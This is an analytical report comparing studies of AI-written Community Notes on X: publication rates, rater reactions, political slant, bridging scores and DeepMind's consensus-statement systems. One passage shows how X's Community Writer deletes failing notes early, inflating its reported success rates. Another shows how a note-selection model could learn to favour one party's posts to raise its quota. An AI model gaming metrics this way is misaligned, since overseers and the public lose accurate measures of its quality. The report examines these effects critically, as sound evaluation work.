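R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* covers every AI writer on X from September 2025 to March 2026. R Street, an American think tank, uses the results to argue against European-style content moderation rules and for a federal law that would override state AI regulation. It therefore has some interest in showing that AI notes work well without regulators, although it relies on the same public data as everyone else.

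In those seven months, 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes, 7.4% of the total. The AI notes became public 18.0% of the time, compared with 8.9% for human notes. Raters also rejected AI notes less often, with 2.3% ending up as Currently Rated Not Helpful, compared with 4.1% of human notes.

Most notes, whether written by AI or humans, never get a decision. To avoid counting unread notes as bad ones, R Street proposed a "verdict success rate", which is the number of notes rated helpful divided by the number rated either helpful or not helpful. The rate was 88.8% for AI notes (5,673 of 6,391) and 68.5% for human notes (35,118 of 51,248).

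R Street treats the verdict success rate as a cleaner measure of quality than the share of notes shown. The rate excludes notes that nobody rated, but it also excludes notes that left and right disagreed about, which stay undecided however many ratings they get. A writer could offend one side with half of its notes and still have a verdict success rate of 90%, so the rate doesn't measure how well a writer bridges.

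The same problem affects R Street's forecast that the number of public AI notes could double. R Street found 7,040 AI notes with too few ratings for a decision, and estimated that 6,193 of them would become public if enough people rated them. This assumes that these notes would succeed as often as those that had already received a decision. Some would surely divide the two sides, and others may have few ratings because raters saw them and didn't think they were worth rating.

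### Why the studies disagree

The table compares the share of notes that became public in Li and Bakker's field test with the share across all of X. The last row comes from De and colleagues, who counted ordinary AI and human notes as a baseline for their study of Collaborative Notes.

| Notes compared | AI notes shown | Human notes shown |
|---|---|---|
| Field test, all notes | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Field test, AI and human notes written within an hour of each other | 21.6% | 22.8% |
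| Field test, notes with at least 30 ratings | 27.9% | 27.0% |
| All of X, September 2025 to March 2026 | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| All of X, February to May 2026 | 14.1% | 9.0% |

The AI figures for all notes range only from 13% to 18%. The human figures vary more, from 9% on X as a whole to 18% in the field test, so the main puzzle is why human notes did twice as well in Li and Bakker's data.

The two figures for human notes probably differ because they cover different posts. R Street's figure includes notes on any post, even obscure ones that hardly any raters will see. It also includes many warnings about cryptocurrency scams, and about 18% of human notes are on posts that the writer doesn't consider misleading. Li and Bakker counted human notes only on posts where users had asked for a note and their AI writer had found something to correct. Such posts get more attention from raters and are more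 likely to contain a clear mistake, which helps human writers as much as AI ones.

Li and Bakker's AI writer had a smaller share of its notes published than people writing on the same posts did. But its share was higher than that of 84.7% of individual human writers on X, and higher than that of 78.4% of those who had written at least 30 notes.

Skipping hard posts also raises a writer's success rate. Li and Bakker found that human-written notes later became public on 7.8% of the posts their system had classified as not needing a note, and on 12.2% of those it had skipped for lack of evidence. Among sports posts, people wrote notes on 94% of those the system had skipped for lack of evidence. A volunteer who attempts posts like these may have a lower success rate than an AI writer that avoids them, but still provide corrections that the AI writer doesn't.

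The AI notes did worse than human notes in the field test, even though raters seemed to like them more. Li and Bakker blame timing. Their system had access to a post only after enough users had flagged it, and on posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. The median human note got 51 ratings and the median AI note got 22. Having fewer ratings lowers a note's intercept and can leave it short of the number it needs to become public.

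To test this explanation, they compared AI and human notes written within an hour of each other on the same post. The two groups had similar numbers of ratings, and the gap in publication almost disappeared. This is probably the fairest comparison available, but it covers only 190 of the 1,614 AI notes.

Li and Bakker also compared only notes with at least 30 ratings, and again the gap disappeared. This check is weaker because notes that become public are easier for raters to find, so the number of ratings is partly a result of success. When they applied the same minimum to posts that had both kinds of note, the AI figure fell to 23.9% while the human figure stayed at 27.0%, although that difference could also be due to chance.

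AI and human notes seem about equally likely to become public when they are written on the same posts and get similar exposure. They differ more consistently in how often raters reject them. In the field test, raters rejected 1.1% of the AI notes and 4.1% of the human ones, and the AI notes had the lower rejection rate in every subset that Li and Bakker examined.

### What X reports about its own writer

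Miller and colleagues evaluated the Community Writer, which they had built themselves. They say they did not try to control for differences in cost or in the posts each AI writer received.

In four weeks of data from June 2026, the Community Writer wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that raters found helpful, but its notes received only 22% of all ratings. These figures imply that its notes were about 1.6 times as likely to become public as other notes, and needed about a quarter as many ratings for each note that became public. R Street found a similar difference for AI writers in general, with 304 ratings for every public AI note and 908 for every public human note.

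This saving matters because ratings are scarce, but part of it comes from the Community Writer deleting notes early when they are doing badly. People can delete their notes too, but few will watch the ratings minute by minute and calculate a note's chances.

Deletion also makes some of the statistics hard to interpret. A writer who has 9 of 100 notes rated helpful and 4 rated not helpful, roughly the human average in R Street's data, has a verdict success rate of 9/13, or 69%. Deleting three of the four unhelpful notes before the algorithm reached a decision would raise the rate to 9/10, or 90%, about what R Street found for AI writers. The writing would be no better, and the share of notes shown would still be 9% if deleted notes stay in the total. X has described its deletion system only as it was in June 2026, so it is unclear how much early deletion improved the AI writers' results in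 the months R Street studied.

Miller and colleagues deal with this by grouping deleted notes with those rated not helpful as "low quality". They also estimate what would have happened if the same deletion rule had applied to every writer. To avoid penalising writers for notes that nobody rated, they calculate success rates among "stable" notes, which have a status, have been deleted or have enough ratings. The Community Writer still had the highest share of helpful notes by this measure. Its lead over the other AI writers was modest, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time.

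They also compare the Community Writer with X's "top writers", the 3.5% of active human writers with the best records. Of the ratings that people gave to the Community Writer's notes, 29% went to notes that became public, compared with 17% for the top writers. Deletion favours the Community Writer in this comparison too, because its unsuccessful notes stop receiving ratings once they are deleted.

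Across the different feeds combined, only about 9% of the posts on which the Community Writer submitted a note ended up with a public one, according to X's counts. That is half the rate R Street found for AI writers a few months earlier. The notes may not have become any worse, since the Community Writer now works through much larger feeds in which fewer users have requested a note on each post. A writer that attempts more doubtful posts will fail more often, even if its notes are just as good, and may still publish more corrections in total.

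Li and Bakker's system was at a disadvantage because its notes arrived late, but by June, X's Community Writer more often proposed notes before human writers did. On posts where it and another writer both proposed notes, its note was first 60% of the time, not counting notes it later deleted. Its notes made up 52% of public notes and received 55% of their views.

### Notes revised with human feedback

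Collaborative Notes, which Grok drafts and then revises in response to raters' suggestions, have so far done much worse than ordinary notes written by either people or AI. De and colleagues, who studied these notes, work at the University of Washington, and two of them co-wrote the position paper with Li and Bakker.

The revisions seemed to help. On average, a note's final version had a higher intercept than its first, and notes that went through more versions improved more, although many got worse at some point. De and colleagues looked at 285 revisions in which Grok had adopted at least one suggestion and both versions had a score. Revisions that adopted a challenge to the note's claim gained about 0.085 more than others, roughly a fifth of the 0.40 a note needs to become public. Suggestions from people who rated many Collaborative Notes were also followed by larger gains.

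Some of this improvement would probably have happened without good advice. X's system replaces a note most readily when raters have rejected it, and some rejected notes will have scored badly because their first few raters happened to be harsh. A new version would tend to score better even if Grok had changed nothing important. De and colleagues adjusted for the starting score when they compared types of suggestion, but they had no comparison group of notes that Grok revised without human feedback.

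Despite the improvements, only 1.8% of Collaborative Notes became public, compared with 14.1% of ordinary AI notes and 9.0% of human notes over the same months. The figure is low partly because a single post can have several versions of a note. Even so, if the 1.8% refers to versions and every public version was on a different post, only about 3% of the posts got a public Collaborative Note.

The main obstacle seems to be a shortage of raters. A note generally needs ten ratings to become public, but the median Collaborative Note had only five raters across all its versions, compared with 12 for ordinary AI notes and 23 for human notes. More than half of the Collaborative Notes therefore had little chance of becoming public, however good they were. The raters were also unusual. Most (83%) had already earned the right to write notes themselves, and they were more politically polarised than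 other raters, which makes agreement across the political divide harder to reach.

Collaborative Notes also went to different posts. No one had proposed an ordinary note on 76.5% of those posts, perhaps because they were harder to check or because few people saw them. De and colleagues can't separate these explanations, so their results don't show whether human feedback would produce more public notes if the posts and the number of raters were the same.

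### What raters praise and criticise

Li and Bakker compared the tags that raters attached to AI and human notes on the same posts. Favourable ratings of AI notes more often included praise for the sources (58%, against 51% for human notes) and slightly more often for unbiased language (48% against 46%). Critical raters were less likely to call an AI note argumentative or biased than a human one (15% against 22%), and less likely to complain of opinion or speculation.

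AI and human notes cite different sources. In the field test, 7.7% of AI notes and 1.6% of human notes cited Reuters, while 4.2% of AI notes and 18.7% of human notes linked to other posts on X. The AI notes were also longer and harder to read. But when Li and Bakker adjusted for length, number of links, reading difficulty and tone, the AI advantage fell only from about 0.10 to 0.09. Raters must have been responding mostly to something else, such as which facts the notes mentioned.

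The most common complaint that sets AI notes apart from human ones is that the post didn't need a note. In the field test, raters gave this reason in 37% of critical ratings of AI notes and 26% of those of human notes. R Street found the same pattern across all AI writers, with 51% for AI notes and 42% for human ones. In one of its examples, a note correctly explained where a meme character came from, although the post was just a joke. Another note pointed out that a public figure was at a conference in Germany, when the post was about what people had discussed there. Assuming a minute and a half per rating, R Street estimates that raters spent about 6,900 hours on AI notes they marked as unnecessary.

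Some of these complaints probably come from people who would rather not see their own side corrected. But Li and Bakker also noticed that their system took jokes and opinions too literally, even though they had instructed it to look at how other users had reacted to the post.

The advantage of Li and Bakker's AI writer also varied by subject. It was largest on health and medicine, followed by conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. Reliable sources on these subjects are easy to find. The AI writer had no clear advantage on posts about AI-generated images and videos, which it had no special tools to detect. R Street suggests that AI writers are naturally good at spotting manipulated media, because they tag 39% of the posts they write about as containing it, compared with 13% for people. But those figures measure only how often AI writers apply the tag. Li and Bakker's result, which is based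 on raters' responses, gives some reason to doubt that AI writers are especially good at spotting manipulated media.

Political rumours can be harder still. In the Agents of Influence article *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, DiResta explains that a question about when polls close is easy to check on an official website. A video that appears to show an election worker doing something suspicious is much harder, because the AI writer first has to work out where and when the events took place, and reliable information may be scarce. She still approves her system's notes before they go to raters.

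X labels AI notes, so raters know when they are judging one. The label could make them harsher or make them trust the note's neutrality more. Neither Li and Bakker nor R Street can measure this effect, because no one showed the same notes to some raters with the label and to others without it. Some hostility clearly exists, since about 5% of the suggestions on Collaborative Notes objected to the use of AI.

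None of the four studies had independent fact-checkers check a sample of the AI notes for accuracy, and raters' approval is an imperfect guide to it. The evidence on the AI notes' accuracy is therefore indirect. Critical raters in the field test called AI and human notes incorrect about equally often (24% and 23%). The AI notes also cited somewhat more reliable sources, scoring 3.5 out of 5 for factual reporting, compared with 3.2 for human notes. However, these scores covered only 58% of the links in AI notes and 38% of those in human notes, and an article in a reliable newspaper may not support the note that cites it. Miller and colleagues cite a study that found 97% of a sample of notes on COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate, but that study appeared in 2024, before AI writers existed.

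### Whether AI notes add to human notes or replace them

By May 2026, AI writers produced about half of the public notes, up from a small share less than a year earlier. In an early count, Columbia Journalism Review reported that eight AI accounts wrote 5% to 10% of the notes visible each day. The AI share was 13.9% over R Street's full seven-month period. Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker* follows the share over time.

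The share of notes written by AI could rise without people writing fewer. Indicator argued in May that AI contributors were replacing people. R Street had earlier concluded the opposite, because people kept writing 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month while AI notes rose from 93 to 8,109 a month. But its data end in March, when AI still wrote only about one note in eight.

According to X's figures for June, the Community Writer's 40,000 or so notes were 41% of the total, so everyone else wrote roughly 58,000 in the same four weeks. Some of those came from other AI writers, but people were evidently still proposing notes at something like their earlier rate.

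Fewer human notes seem to be reaching the public, though. In R Street's data, about 170 human notes a day became public. In June, all writers except the Community Writer, including the other AI writers, produced about 120 a day in total. These are estimates from two sources that count notes slightly differently and cover different times of year, but a fall of around 30% is large enough to take seriously.

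Miller and colleagues report that 86% more notes became public each day in September 2026 than just before X began allowing AI writers. If both sets of figures are right, the number of public notes by AI writers has risen by far more than the number by human writers has fallen.

It is less clear that AI caused the human decline. Raters may have already settled on an AI note by the time a volunteer's note arrives. AI writers may also be taking the easier posts and leaving people with those on which raters are unlikely to agree. But some of the decline may have nothing to do with AI. Indicator's *Community Notes: Big in Japan* reported that the programme shrank in 2025, with 8.4% fewer people writing notes each month. AI writers published almost nothing until that autumn, so they can't explain much of the decline before then.

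X could find out by withholding AI notes from a random sample of posts and counting how many human notes are written on those posts and become public. The Community Writer already chooses posts at random when it tests a second draft, so X has the means to do this. Miller and colleagues report no such experiment.

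## Political slant in the drafting model and what cross-group rating filters out

Language models write about half of the notes that the public now sees on X. If those models favour one party, their notes might too. Raters from both sides must approve a note before it appears. This should keep out slanted writing, but it is a poor safeguard against a model that writes fair notes correcting one party far more often than the other.

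*Slant* means treating one political side more favourably than the other when the facts don't justify it. A note that embarrasses a party isn't necessarily slanted, since the party may have said something false.

### Four ways to slant a correction

Suppose a post says that unemployment has doubled under a governor, when it has risen from 4% to 5%. An AI writer that corrects the post could show slant in its choice of:

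- **Wording.** The note calls the post "a desperate smear" before giving the right figures.
- **Facts.** The note gives the right figures but leaves out that unemployment fell in every neighbouring state.
- **Sources.** The note links to the governor's press office instead of the statistics agency that collected the figures.
- **Posts.** The note is faultless, but the writer ignores an equally false post in which the governor's supporters claim that unemployment has halved.

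A reader can find slanted wording, facts or sources in a single note, but has to compare many posts with and without notes to detect slant in which posts were chosen.

A model's sources can also affect which posts it corrects. Li and Bakker's AI writer skipped 6.9% of the posts it retrieved because it couldn't find enough evidence. If professional fact-checkers spent more of their time on one party, a model that relies on their articles would correct that party more often, even if it treated every post alike.

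### What counts as neutral

Measuring slant requires a definition of neutral, and the common tests of language models define it differently. In one, people from both parties judge which way a model's answers lean, and an answer counts as neutral if the two sides find it equally fair. What counts as neutral then shifts with public opinion, so if one party comes to believe something false, a true answer will start to look slanted.

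Another test is to give the model mirrored requests, such as a speech for a Democratic senator and one for a Republican, and compare the results. A model is neutral by this standard if it treats both sides equally. The standard works well for speeches and jokes but less well for fact-checking, because the two senators may not have made the same number of false claims.

To measure the political slant of sources, researchers often use ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that classifies news outlets. In *Request a Note*, Chuai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) convert its categories into a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right) and place both "Least Biased" and "Pro-Science" outlets at zero, so a science website counts as neutral even if one party distrusts it. They could score the sources of only about a fifth of all notes.

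The midpoint of Community Notes' scale of rater factors, set at zero, depends on who rates notes and how they have rated in the past, so it need not match the political centre of the country.

A model's result on a general test may also be a poor guide to slant in its notes. A model that leans clearly to one side when asked about abortion may show no slant when it corrects the date of a photograph. Li and Bakker also told their system to look for evidence from left, centre and right outlets, and to write notes that people with different viewpoints would approve of. They report no separate test of slant in the models they used. The most direct evidence about their notes is how raters on the left and right rated them.

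### The filtering argument

The argument that bridging removes slant has three premises: raters can notice the slant, raters from both sides see the note, and the scoring penalizes one-sided support. If all three hold, a slanted note stays hidden regardless of the political slant of the model that wrote it.

The premise about the score is the most secure, because X designed the score for this purpose. The R Street Institute describes a further safeguard, labelled FIRM_REJECT in X's data. It blocks a note if the early ratings split sharply along political lines, even if the note has dozens of ratings, most of them favourable. The note stays undecided in case raters from the other side come to support it.

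However, strong slant lowers a note's score much more than mild slant does. Suppose a note gets an average rating of 0.95 from the left and 0.65 from the right. With rater factors of −1 and +1, a baseline of 0.3 and no penalty terms, its intercept is 0.5 and its factor is −0.15. Both values are well within X's 2025 limits for publication. A model could slant all its notes this much and still get them published.

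Cross-group rating relies on both sides seeing a note, but this often doesn't happen because most notes get few ratings and raters choose what to rate. The note then usually stays hidden, so the public misses a correction rather than seeing a slanted one. But missing corrections can together create a slant. If one party's supporters tend to ignore notes about their own side while the other party's supporters rate everything, the public will see fewer corrections of the first party.

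Whether raters notice slant depends on where it is. Loaded wording is hard to miss because it is in the note itself. The raters' tags suggest that slanted wording is not a particular weakness of AI notes, and a program that detects abusive language also gave AI notes lower scores for it than human notes. However, Li and Bakker report the tags for all raters combined, not separately for each political side.

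A missing fact is harder to notice, because the rater has to know it already. Bridging helps because supporters of the party that the omission hurts are the most likely to know what the note left out. If neither side knows the fact, though, raters won't notice the omission. In Li and Bakker's data, critical raters complained of missing key points about equally often for AI notes (38%) and human notes (39%).

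Raters can follow a note's link to inspect its source, but many will already have an opinion of the outlet. They may reject an accurate note because they dislike the newspaper it cites. In that case the score filters out a source because one side distrusts it, whether or not the source is slanted.

The score also measures disagreement along only one dimension, so it can miss slant along any other. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Algorithmic resolution of crowd-sourced moderation on X in polarized settings across countries*, point out that X developed and tested Community Notes in the United States, where a single dimension describes political disagreement well. How well the method fits other countries is largely unexplored.

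The argument does not hold for the choice of posts. A rater judges one note on one post and cannot tell from the note which other posts the writer passed over.

### A hundred accurate notes

Suppose the supporters of two parties publish 1,000 misleading posts per party in a month. An AI writer drafts notes correcting 90 posts from Party A's supporters and 10 from Party B's. All 100 notes are accurate, fair in tone and well sourced, and 80% of the raters on each side find each note helpful, so the algorithm correctly publishes them all. Readers then see nine corrections of Party A's supporters for every one of Party B's, although both groups published the same number of misleading posts.

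No rater made a mistake. Once the algorithm has estimated the raters' leniency and viewpoints, a note's score depends only on that note's ratings, so the formula doesn't compare notes about one party with notes about the other. If the writer had instead corrected 50 posts from each party, with notes of the same quality and the same ratings, every score would have been the same.

The 100 notes don't prove that the writer is slanted, either. If Party A's supporters had published 9,000 misleading posts and Party B's 1,000, the same 90 and 10 notes would cover 1% of each party's misleading posts, which is even treatment. In the original case, they cover 9% of Party A's and 1% of Party B's. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to count the misleading posts that nobody corrected.

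Regular raters might notice the pattern anyway, since they see many notes. But as raters, they could respond only by voting down notes that deserve to pass. This would reduce corrections of Party A without adding any of Party B. To fix the imbalance, people would have to write the missing notes themselves.

### How the left and right rated AI notes

In their field test, Li and Bakker divided raters by their factors into a left group (below −0.15), a right group (above 0.15) and a neutral group between them. They then estimated how much higher each group rated AI notes than human ones on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference was 0.098 among neutral raters and 0.095 on the left, but only about 0.012 on the right, which is too small to count as a clear preference.

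The averages for each note, without adjusting for some raters being more generous than others, show the same difference in a milder form.

| Raters | AI notes, average share of helpful ratings | Human notes, average share of helpful ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Right | 73.1% | 67.5% |

By this measure, raters on both the left and the right preferred the AI notes to the human notes, but the preference was about half as large on the right. The AI notes were 6.4 percentage points more popular on the left than on the right, while the human notes were almost equally popular on both sides.

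Li and Bakker's main model treats viewpoint as a continuous scale. For a rater with factor f, the AI advantage is

0.104 − 0.087f − 0.190f²

The advantage peaks slightly left of centre. It falls to zero at a factor of about +0.55 on the right and about −1.0 on the left, and the formula predicts that raters beyond those points prefer human notes. This prediction is less reliable at the extremes, because a simple curve can fit most raters well and still be wrong about the most partisan ones.

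The most obvious of several explanations for why the AI advantage nearly vanishes on the right is that the AI notes lean left. Adjusting for the text features that Li and Bakker measured, such as length and tone, barely changed the difference between left and right, so any lean isn't in those features. But none of them is a measure of political slant, and a calm, short, readable note can still leave out the fact that matters most to one side.

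Any slant is more likely to appear in the sources that AI notes cite. In the field test, 4.2% of AI notes cited the BBC, compared with 1.1% of human notes. The shares were 3.9% and 0.7% for the fact-checking site Snopes, and 2.4% and 0.8% for CNN. R Street found a similar preference across all AI writers on X, which also often cited Reuters, the Associated Press and PolitiFact. Of their roughly 67,700 links, 1,020 were to Al Jazeera and 526 were to the Times of Israel. When they disputed a factual claim, AI writers cited American statistical agencies more often than human writers did.

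Many American conservatives distrust established news organisations and fact-checkers, so links to these sources could lower the ratings they give accurate notes. Li and Bakker found no clear penalty for citing the BBC, Snopes or CNN, and notes that cited Reuters got slightly higher ratings. However, they estimated these effects for all raters together, so a bonus from raters on the left could have cancelled out a penalty from those on the right.

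Another explanation is that raters on the right react to the label marking a note as AI-written. This would require distrust of AI to be stronger on the right than on the left, and there is little evidence that it is. Some raters of Collaborative Notes objected to the use of AI, but De and colleagues don't report whether the objections came mostly from one side.

The mix of posts can't explain much of the difference. If most posts in the field test came from the right, raters on the right would have seen their own side corrected repeatedly and might have rated even a fair note lower. But they should then have rated human notes on those posts lower too. When Li and Bakker kept only the posts with both kinds of note, AI notes still averaged 77.3% among raters on the left and 72.3% among raters on the right, while the human averages stayed at 68.1% and 67.5%.

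A different mix of notes might explain the difference in slant between AI and human notes. AI writers can only submit notes that call a post misleading, whereas people can also write notes that defend it. Li and Bakker don't mention leaving these defences out of their comparison. If a post by a Republican attracts one human note that corrects it and another that defends it, left-leaning raters may like the correction and right-leaning raters the defence. The two notes would look balanced on average, even though each is more divisive than the AI note on the same post. Li and Bakker could check this by comparing AI notes only with human notes that also call the post misleading.

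Separating posts by the author's party would also help, and researchers could do this without a new experiment because the ratings are public. If AI notes lean left, raters on the right should rate them relatively low even when they correct a Democrat. If raters on the right instead dislike seeing their own side corrected, they should rate those notes highly.

R Street reports that 15.8% of AI notes about politics passed the filter and became public, compared with 5.7% of human ones. These rates make it unlikely that AI notes are so slanted that one side routinely blocks them. They don't show that AI writes better political notes, because the two groups of notes were on different posts.

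### Whose posts receive notes

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) made the largest count of notes by party in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*. They analysed 218,382 English-language notes from January 2023 to June 2024 that marked a post as misleading. They inferred the party of each post's author from the accounts the author followed, and used a language model to analyse the author's posts when two methods disagreed.

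About 60% of the notes were on posts by Republicans and 40% on posts by Democrats. Among notes that raters found helpful, the Republican share rose to 70%, or 13,658 notes against 5,911. The imbalance was greatest on health, where Republicans had written 82% of the posts with a helpful note, and smallest on the economy, at 64%. The ratio of helpful notes on Republican posts to those on Democratic posts also depended on the method used to identify a poster's party. It was 2.3 to 1 with the combined method, but 1.7 or 2.1 to 1 with only one way of reading the follower data.

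Chuai and colleagues studied an earlier step, the choice of which posts to write about. They collected 98,685 English-language posts on which at least five users had requested a note between July 2024 and May 2025. On a scale from −1 (Democratic) to 1 (Republican), the users who wrote these posts averaged −0.035, almost exactly balanced. Just over half of the posts received a note. The odds of receiving one were about 11% higher for posts by the most Republican users than for posts by the most Democratic ones, after adjusting for topic and for how misleading the post seemed. The researchers could estimate a party score for fewer than half of the users who wrote the posts.

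Chuai and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to judge how misleading each post was. It agreed with a group of trained student assistants on 80% of a sample of 200 posts. This is respectable, but the model could still rate one party's posts as less misleading than they are, and the adjustment would then add the model's slant to the result. Researchers who study slant in AI notes will face the same problem if they use a language model to decide which posts deserved a correction.

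Both datasets end before X admitted its first AI writer in September 2025, so they record people's choices, and AI writers may choose differently. Li and Bakker found that politics and elections made up 21% to 25% of posts whether the notes came from their AI writer, from people or from both. Their AI writer therefore didn't avoid political posts in general, but these figures don't show which party's posts it corrected.

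### The case that unequal correction is fair

Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk justified the move away from professional fact-checkers by accusing them of bias against Republicans, but Renault and colleagues found that Republicans also received most of the corrections in a system that requires agreement from both sides. They argue that this is mainly because Republicans share more false claims, which even a neutral fact-checker would correct more often.

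Renault and colleagues checked two other explanations. One was that Republicans might post more, but in a random sample of 474,394 English-language posts, Democrats had written more than Republicans, even after Musk bought the platform. The other was that Democrats might write most of the notes and prefer to target Republicans. The researchers argue that the bridging algorithm should then have reduced the imbalance by rejecting partisan notes. Instead, the share of notes targeting Republicans rose from 60% of proposed notes to 70% of those rated helpful.

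This is good evidence that the corrections weren't merely partisan attacks. It is weaker evidence that Republicans mislead people 2.3 times as often, because the bridging algorithm can't correct for writers putting more effort into one party's posts. For example, each party's supporters might publish 1,000 misleading posts, and writers might submit accurate notes on 600 of the Republican posts and 400 of the Democratic ones. If Republican raters were slightly more willing than Democratic raters to accept corrections of their own side, 10% of the notes on Republican posts might become public, compared with 7% of those on Democratic posts. The public would then see 60 corrections of Republicans and 28 of Democrats. The Republican share would rise from 60% of submitted notes to 68% of public ones, much as it did in the real data, even though both parties were equally misleading.

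The data don't show that Republican raters are more accepting, but the example shows that the rise alone can't settle the question.

Some of that evidence comes from links shared by politicians. *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites* reports that between 2016–2018 and 2020–2022, the share of links that led to untrustworthy websites rose from 5.9% to 11.3% among Republicans and fell from 0.8% to 0.3% among Democrats. Because these figures don't depend on who writes or rates notes, they support the view that the difference between the parties is real. However, they rely on someone's list of untrustworthy websites and cover politicians rather than ordinary users.

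SynoSys' *Do Community Notes have a party preference?*, an analysis of German notes, makes the same case for Germany, where critics also accuse fact-checkers of favouring the left. It argues that correcting the right more often need not be a sign of bias if false claims are more common among right-wing populists.

A fair AI writer in the United States would therefore probably correct Republicans more often than Democrats. An even split would be a poor target, because a writer could reach it only by ignoring false claims on one side or hunting for trivial ones on the other. But a writer could still be slanted against Republicans, for example if it corrected them nine times as often as Democrats when the fair ratio was two to one.

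The bridging score could even create such a slant. In Renault and colleagues' data, 10.4% of notes on Republicans' posts became public, compared with 6.8% on Democrats' posts. X sets an AI writer's quota by its success with raters, so a writer could raise its quota by favouring whichever party's posts yield more successful notes. The Notable Post Model, which picks posts for X's Community Writer, also learns from past outcomes, including how earlier notes on the same author's posts fared. It could learn to favour one party's posts without anyone intending this, even if the language model that writes the notes had no slant.

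Miller and colleagues break down the public notes by topic, but not by the party of the people being corrected. An audit could start with a random sample of posts from the feeds that X gives to AI writers. A panel drawn from both parties would judge which posts were misleading, without knowing which had received notes. The auditors could then compare the share of each party's misleading posts that the AI writers had corrected.

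## Generating many statements and picking the one all sides are likely to accept

Community Notes waits for people to rate the notes that writers submit. A language model can instead read what the members of a group think, write many statements for them, and offer only the ones they are likely to accept. Google DeepMind built the two best-known systems of this kind, both for small groups discussing public policy.

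The design has three automatic steps, usually followed by a vote. A language model, the generator, reads everyone's opinions and writes *candidate statements*. A scorer, or *simulated rater*, then predicts how much each person would agree with each candidate. Finally, a fixed rule combines the predictions and picks a winner, or a few finalists for people to vote on. Supernotes, a system that merges existing Community Notes into one, has the same structure.

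Suppose three people disagree about lowering the voting age to 16, and the scorer predicts, on a scale from 1 to 7, how strongly each would agree with three candidate statements.

| Candidate | Ana | Ben | Carl | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the voting age to 16 now | 7 | 7 | 2 | 5.3 | 2 |
| Keep it at 18 and teach more politics in school | 2 | 3 | 7 | 4.0 | 2 |
| Let 16-year-olds vote in local elections first | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5 |

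The first candidate wins if the rule is to pick the highest average score, although Carl dislikes it. Picking the candidate with the highest minimum score selects the third instead, and only this rule gives a bridging score. Both rules are limited to the statements the generator wrote. Without the third candidate, someone would be left with a score of 2 whatever the rule.

### The first consensus writer

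In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model, to write consensus statements for groups of four or five people in the UK. The 3,211 participants wrote short opinions on questions such as whether to tax sugary drinks, then rated the model's statements for agreement and quality.

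The team fine-tuned the generator on statements with an average quality rating of at least 6 out of 7. They did not filter these statements by agreement, because they wanted the candidates to take a variety of positions. They also used the ratings to train a reward model to predict, from one person's written opinion, which of two statements that person would agree with more.

For a new group, the system wrote 16 candidates and picked the one with the highest average predicted agreement. The average is one case of a more general formula the team used:

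W = (average of u^(1 − α))^(1 / (1 − α))

Here u is a person's predicted agreement and α sets how heavily the rule penalizes inequality. At α = 0 the formula is the plain average. As α grows, the least satisfied person counts for more, and in the limit only that person counts. At α = 1 the formula is the geometric mean, and "Lower the voting age to 16 now" drops from 5.3 to 4.6 and ranks below the local-elections statement.

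The choice of α made no reliable difference to people's average agreement or to the agreement of the strongest dissenter. The candidates may have been too similar for the rules to often pick different ones, since one model had written them all from the same opinions.

Bakker and colleagues compared their full system with three simpler ones. Two used the original Chinchilla with only a written instruction, either with or without examples of good consensus statements. Groups preferred the full system to these more than 70% of the time. They also preferred it, by a smaller margin, to the third system, a fine-tuned generator that wrote a single statement without any selection. On the scale of the team's statistical model, fine-tuning raised agreement by 0.40, and choosing the best of 16 candidates raised it by another 0.12.

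About half of the discussions started with people on both sides of the question. In 41% of those, everyone in the group at least mildly agreed with a statement from the full system. 65% of the time, people also preferred the best of its statements to the best opinion another member had written. This result is weaker than it sounds because the members had been giving their own views, not trying to write something everyone could accept.

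In one published example, three people discussed whether to lower speed limits. One wanted lower limits to reduce pollution and deaths, another thought the limits were mainly fine, and the third wanted to lower some limits in built-up areas. The system's consensus statement called the current limits appropriate, asked for stricter enforcement near schools, and proposed teaching drivers how speed affects fuel use and pollution. It included the first person's reasons but not the lower limits she wanted.

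### One group and the Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the second system, which picks a statement by election instead of by average. It is called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. The system serves as a mediator, collecting each person's views privately and then proposing a statement to the whole group.

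Suppose five people discuss the voting age, with three in favour of lowering it to 16 and two against.

Each person first has five minutes to write an opinion in private. In the study, these opinions averaged 65 words. The generator, again a fine-tuned Chinchilla, takes all five opinions and produces 16 candidate statements. A smaller reward model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the 16. The machine then combines the five predicted rankings using the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares candidates in pairs and prevents near-identical candidates from splitting the vote.

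The machine repeats this process to produce several finalists, so the five people see only statements selected using the reward model. They rate and rank these statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks the group's statement from their rankings.

The winning statement might support lowering the voting age because 16-year-olds can work and pay tax. Each person then writes a private critique of it. One opponent might object that the statement ignores how little most schools teach about politics. The machine uses the critiques, the original opinions and the winning statement to write new candidates, then holds another simulated election. The new finalists might support the lower age only if schools teach politics first. People rank these too, then choose between the original winner and the revised one. The whole round takes about 15 minutes.

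### Results of the Habermas Machine experiments

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. They also agreed with it more strongly, even after the researchers adjusted for its greater length (126 words versus 105).

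A separate group of 155 readers found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. They saw no clear difference in whether the statements included the minority's view or summarised the opinions fairly.

The machine did modestly better than amateurs, in a comparison that didn't include critiques. It also wrote at least 16 statements in seconds and discarded most of them, while a person wrote one in several minutes. The result supports using the machine where no trained mediator is available, but it is little evidence that the machine could or couldn't replace a good one.

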